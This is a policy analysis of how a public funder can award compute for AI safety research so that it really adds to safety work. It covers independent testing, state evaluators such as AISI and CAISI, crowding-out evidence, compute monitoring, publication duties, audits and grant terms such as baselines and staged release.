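The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Developers pay some outside testers, and other testers don't disclose whether they are free to publish. Only OpenAI said how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it said that testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Public funders could pay the testers instead, but the testers would still need early access to models.

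A consortium could give outsiders that access. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes one led by two US government research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute models and compute credits. Government-funded researchers would work on problems that companies face when they deploy AI, and the companies would get early access to the results and keep full commercial rights.

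Kraprayoon expects companies to join because they need secure products to win business in regulated industries. That gives them a strong incentive to work on reliability, which customers already pay for, but a much weaker one to do research that might show a company shouldn't release its next model. A funder could make up for this by choosing the projects itself and guaranteeing the researchers' right to publish.

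Of the official's applicants, the large developer has the best models and needs support the least. The official could ask it to give the university group access to one of those models, which might help safety research more than giving the developer's own team another 500,000 hours.

### The case for state evaluators

Government evaluators can help funders apply these criteria by checking developers' claims about themselves, which funders would otherwise have to take on trust. IFP recommends that Congress give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced AI, at least $84m a year. AISI spends slightly more, roughly $89m a year according to Mint.

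IFP argues that AI companies' plans to automate their own research could make models improve much faster and leave less time to prepare defences. It is uncertain how large this risk is, but it thinks governments are poorly equipped to measure what is happening and need better evidence than open letters and companies' private studies. A capable evaluator would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. IFP also wants CAISI to advise senior officials directly, write guidelines on managing fast progress, and help develop ways for outsiders to verify what AI developers are doing.

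A state evaluator can work with secret information about weapons and has no product to sell. Its tests can also serve many funders, whereas a small foundation could never afford to test a frontier model properly. These are good reasons to pay for basic state testing before giving more compute to individual developers.

However, a government evaluator can find a dangerous ability without being able to remove it or stop a release. It competes with companies for staff, and AISI has already lost its chief scientist to Resolution. Ministers may change its priorities. IFP wants CAISI to lead a verification project jointly with industry, and an evaluator may find it harder to criticise companies it works with. The government institute in the official's pile should therefore have to meet the same standards as the other four applicants, including a commitment to publish unfavourable results where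 security allows.

The official could use these criteria for all five:

| Criterion | What to ask for | How an applicant could game it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the work | Safety and capability results on the same model, before and after | Choose benchmarks that improve with any bigger model | High |
| Conduct | A list of incidents, who found them and what changed | Stay silent or avoid testing | High |
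| Security | An outside team's attempt to break in or get out | Show policies and certificates | High if the model could be dangerous |
| Governance | Cases where someone stopped or delayed a project | Create a committee that leaders can override | Medium |
| Ability to use compute | A short trial and named engineers | Ask for more hours than the team can use | Medium |
| Written commitments | Promises inside the grant agreement | Keep the right to rewrite them | Low unless enforceable |
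| Outside ratings | Grades by area and the evidence behind them | Publish more without changing practice | Low |

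## How can a funder make sure the support adds to safety?

A developer can use an award exactly as it promised and still do hardly any more safety work than before. In the earlier example, a developer uses 5 of its 100 units of compute for safety research and receives 5 more that it may use only for safety. If it cuts its own contribution to 2, safety research gets 7 units instead of 10, and capability research gets 3 more than it had.

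If a funder pays for 5 units of safety compute but the developer uses only 2 more than it would have without the award, the other 3 have displaced compute the developer would have supplied itself. The additionality of the award is then 40 per cent, and each extra unit of safety compute costs the funder two and a half times the normal price.

### Does public money replace private money?

Economists have studied whether government grants and tax credits for ordinary research and development (R&D) displace companies' own spending. Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, combined 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies and 251 of the effect of tax credits. After correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to report mainly statistically significant results, they found that an extra dollar of either kind of support led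 companies to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money, so a $1 grant raised total R&D by a little over $1.

Only 8.4 per cent of the subsidy estimates showed crowding out, meaning that companies cut their own spending. Ugur, in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, reports that about 40 to 45 per cent of estimates show either crowding out or no extra private spending. This higher figure includes cases where companies may have kept up their old spending, so that the grant added its full value to total spending. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, a review of 52 studies, rejects crowding out but also finds no substantial extra private spending. *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D* is slightly more positive, because most of the studies it reviews find that public and private spending rise together.

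The size of the subsidy seems to matter. *Additionality or crowding out* (2016), a study of French companies, found more crowding out at medium to high levels of subsidy. Ugur and Trushin describe earlier work in which crowding out was more likely when the subsidy was a very small or very large part of a company's R&D. Dimos and colleagues found that subsidies worked better for manufacturers, but not for high-tech companies, the group closest to AI developers.

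None of these studies would detect the displacement in the example. The developer still pays for 100 units of its own, so an economist who measured its R&D spending would find no crowding out, even though 3 units moved from one kind of research to another within the same budget. The studies are therefore fairly reassuring about whether companies keep up their research spending, but they show little about whether support for safety stays in safety. Nobody seems to have measured this second question at an AI developer.

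### What can a compute provider see?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. Providers' billing records already show how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. Providers can also classify a customer's work from signals such as power use and network traffic, at least when the customer isn't trying to disguise it. Chips that securely count their own calculations would need 18 months to four years of development, and about four more years to become widespread.

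In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work about 98 per cent of the time, using readings that the chips already produce and without seeing any code or data.

That would help the official catch gross misuse. If the university group said it would study an existing model but then used its chips to train a new one for six weeks, the official could ask why. But safety and capability researchers both train new models and run existing ones. The young company will train a model whether it cares more about control or about performance, and the chip readings may be much the same either way. To tell the difference, a provider would need to see the code and the data, which customers normally keep private.

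Even someone who has read the code may be unable to tell whether a project serves safety or capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, predicts that most research will be a mixture of the two. For example, teaching a model to check its own reasoning may both make its mistakes easier to find and improve its answers. A company also knows much more than any regulator about what it hopes to gain from an experiment.

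A provider also sees only what runs on its own machines. The official's records would show all 5 donated units going to safety work, but the cut from 5 to 2 took place in another, commercial data centre. However closely the official monitors the award, the official can't detect displacement unless the recipient also reports how it uses its other compute.

### Minimum shares and a duty to publish

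The AI Futures Project would avoid the displacement problem by setting minimum shares of a company's total compute. It would also replace most judgements about what counts as safety research with a duty to publish.

Under the proposal, the US government would require frontier developers to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models while developing new ones more slowly. A company might try to get round the customer minimum by having a customer generate training data with its models and buying the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

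The safety minimum would start much lower, at about 5 per cent. The group chose a level at which the outcome would be acceptable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. The rules would then work as follows:

- Companies publish the results of all work done with the safety compute.
- They also publish the code, apart from exceptions that auditors approve in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design.
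- Safety researchers can ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, case by case.
- The auditors see the full records and make sure that any progress in capability is published.
- The government adjusts the rules until they produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raises the minimum, for example to 25 per cent.

Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits. Even 5 per cent of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 was about $278m, more than 100 times the value of the official's whole pool.

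Publication discourages cheating because it takes away the advantage a company would get from secret capability research. Suppose a discovery would put a company two months ahead of its rivals. If it publishes the discovery and the code immediately, its rivals can make the same progress, and the company gains no lead from the compute it used. It would do better to do capability research on compute it doesn't have to report on. An auditor only has to check that the work is public, not judge what the researchers intended.

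The incentive to cheat comes back if rivals can't use the finding immediately. A company that publishes six months late gets a six-month lead, and code that runs only on its own secret systems may help nobody else. Many researchers also want to publish. A university group hoping for a famous paper on making models more capable would gladly publish it, so the official would still have to judge the group's topic before making the award.

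When a company publishes capability progress, every other developer can use it. When the AI Futures Project modelled its full minimums, it assumed that the 25 per cent for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent spent directly on capability research, which would double the effective amount of capability research. Nobody has tested the rule on a real company.

The main drawback of requiring publication is that safety research may become less relevant. To protect their newest algorithms, companies may keep their most advanced systems out of any experiment they have to publish. Safety teams would then study older models, and their findings might not apply to the newest ones. Exceptions to the requirement reduce this problem, but each one also makes it easier for a company to hide capability research. The AI Futures Project, which worked out these ideas in about a week,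 calls them tentative and says it is unsure of the best balance.

Besides the minimum shares, the proposal's options are a temporary pause, a rule that companies may use only older models to automate AI research, and a limit on the risk each company may create. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing US statute explicitly mentions the allocation of compute. A funder has an easier task than a regulator because it can write a duty to publish into an agreement that the recipient chooses to sign.

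### Should auditors judge the work instead?

The AI Futures Project describes an alternative to publication that it considers competitive with its own plan. Companies would keep their safety work private, and outside auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would adjust the safety minimum based on that estimate.

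| | Duty to publish | Audit of private work |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to check | Whether results and code are public | Whether the work is about safety, and how much it helps capability |
| Who can check | Anyone, except for the parts withheld | Auditors with access to the company's systems |
| Effect on the research | Teams may avoid the newest models | Teams can use the newest models |
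| Who can use the findings | Everyone | Mainly the company |
| How a recipient could cheat | Publish late or leave out essential details | Mislead the auditors or put pressure on them |

A duty to publish is usually better than audits for a public funder, because much of the public benefit is lost if the findings stay secret. Audits make more sense when the research has to use a company's newest model and the funder can't get access to it any other way.

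Audits also need to be worth their cost. Suppose five auditors cost $200,000 each a year, or $1m in total. That would be a tiny expense for checking a minimum share of a frontier developer's compute. But the 500,000 GPU-hours that the largest company wants from the official are worth only $1.25m, so the audit would cost almost as much as the award.

Recipients' staff could provide some of the same information more cheaply. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. A funder can't protect whistleblowers as well as a law can, but it can require recipients to let their staff report misuse directly to the funder.

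### How to write the terms of a grant

The most direct protection against displacement is a baseline, the amount of safety work that a recipient must keep funding with its own resources. In the example, the developer would have to keep using 5 units of its own. If it cut that to 2, the funder could withhold 3 of the 5 units it had promised.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a US tax credit worth 25 per cent of what a company invests in research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, the company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and keep a public safety policy. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

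Dimos and colleagues found that tax credits work best when they reward only increases in investment. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a company that invests $40m and gets a credit of $10m. If the company had invested $39m the year before, it would earn the whole credit by adding $1m. A credit for the increase alone, at the same rate, would be $250,000. Haykel's proposal also counts work on data privacy and on how people work with AI, so a company could qualify partly with research that its customers already pay for. A tax credit also doesn't help a start-up without profits unless the company can take it in cash or sell it, as Haykel suggests.

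Last year's spending is only a rough guide to what a recipient would have done without help. Suppose a developer's total compute is about to double from 100 to 200 units, and its safety compute would have doubled from 5 to 10 units anyway. If the agreement requires the developer to supply only last year's 5 units, it could use the funder's compute for the other 5 and do no extra safety work. Requiring 5 per cent of total compute would prevent this, because the developer would have to supply all 10 units itself. A shrinking company could meet a percentage while cutting its safety work, so the agreement should also set a minimum in GPU-hours.

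Companies can also meet a baseline by relabelling existing work as safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that unclear rules for counting AI costs and compute create loopholes in laws that depend on those numbers. Grant agreements have the same weakness, because a company that counts its product tests as safety research this year but didn't last year will seem to be doing more safety work even if nothing has changed. The funder should therefore fix a list of activities that count as safety research before the award and apply it to both years.

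A baseline works best together with other terms:

| Term | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of the recipient's own safety compute | Displacement | The recipient might have done more anyway |
| Release in stages | Spending the whole award on a project that has failed or changed its purpose | Delays between stages |
| Usage logs | Using the hours for something plainly different | They don't show whether the work is about safety |
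| Publication, except for dangerous findings | Secret capability research | Recipients may avoid their newest systems |
| Repayment | Keeping the benefit of a broken promise | Small recipients may be unable to pay |

Recipients shouldn't decide alone which findings are too dangerous to publish, because a company could describe any valuable discovery as dangerous. The funder could ask a state institute such as AISI to decide, and could require a public summary of anything withheld so that other researchers at least know the work exists.

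Repayment deters misuse only if the recipient expects it to cost more than the misuse would gain. If a company diverts compute hours worth $100,000, has a one in four chance of being caught, and would have to repay only their value, it still gains $75,000 on average. The repayment would have to exceed $400,000 to deter the company, and a demand that large could bankrupt a small company over an honest mistake. Withholding the hours that the recipient hasn't yet used is usually simpler.

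### Which of these terms do existing schemes use?

British schemes use several of these terms, but their published rules don't combine them. AISI pays Alignment Project grants in arrears against milestones, which lets it stop paying for a project that goes wrong. Its guidance for applicants mentions neither a baseline nor repayment, although each team also signs a funding agreement with further terms. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund covers all of a project's eligible costs, which must be reasonable and necessary for the research. This rule doesn't test whether the applicant could pay for the research without the grant. Without a baseline, a laboratory might charge the grant for a researcher it already employs and spend the money it saves on something else.

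The AI Security Institute expects recipients of its smaller Challenge Fund grants to report on financial and other measures and to attend regular progress meetings. The fund also asks for research that wouldn't otherwise happen, so it comes closest to dealing with displacement.

AIRR already has much of what is needed for usage logs. Alam (2026) reports that research teams had used AIRR's online portal to manage about 900 projects since July 2025. With that many projects, officials would probably have to check a sample and look closely only at the largest awards.

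AIRR's calls only partly test for additionality. *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), an earlier call for scientific projects, asked for high ambition "and/or" an opportunity that would be impossible without AIRR. A project could meet that criterion on ambition alone, although applicants also had to show that their progress depended on more compute. The call set no baseline for applicants' own compute and didn't mention publication or repayment. UKRI's *Schedule 1*, the grant terms for Isambard-AI, makes research organisations responsible for their staff's compliance.

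UKRI has more experience releasing compute in stages. Its Innovator route did so, and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* invites teams to test their software with a small Gateway award before they apply for more. Coefficient Giving also split its grant to Resolution, but tied the second part to hiring and compute needs.

### What monitoring costs small recipients

Every condition takes up time that a small team could spend on research. If reporting takes two days a month and a researcher's day costs £300, reporting costs £7,200 a year. That is less than 1 per cent of a £1m grant but 14 per cent of a £50,000 one, and both grants are within the Alignment Project's normal range. Researchers also need time to tidy and explain code before anyone else can use it.

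Funders can reduce this burden by matching the terms to how much of its own money or compute a recipient could shift away from safety work. The university group has little compute of its own, so requiring a baseline would achieve almost nothing. The official could rely on the machine's logs, a short final report and a published paper.

A foundation that hears about the non-profit laboratory's free compute might reduce its next grant, so the award might displace other donors' money instead of the laboratory's own. Before making the award, the official could ask for a list of the laboratory's existing funding and check with the largest donors.

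The young company needs stricter terms, since it has both its own compute and a product to finish. The official could set a baseline, release the hours in stages and require publication. The company might lose its only advantage over much larger rivals if it published its code, so the official could let it publish the results at once and the code six months later. That would weaken the deterrent, but more companies would be able to accept the terms. If the company still refused, the official could offer the hours to the university group and the non-profit laboratory on condition that they publish.
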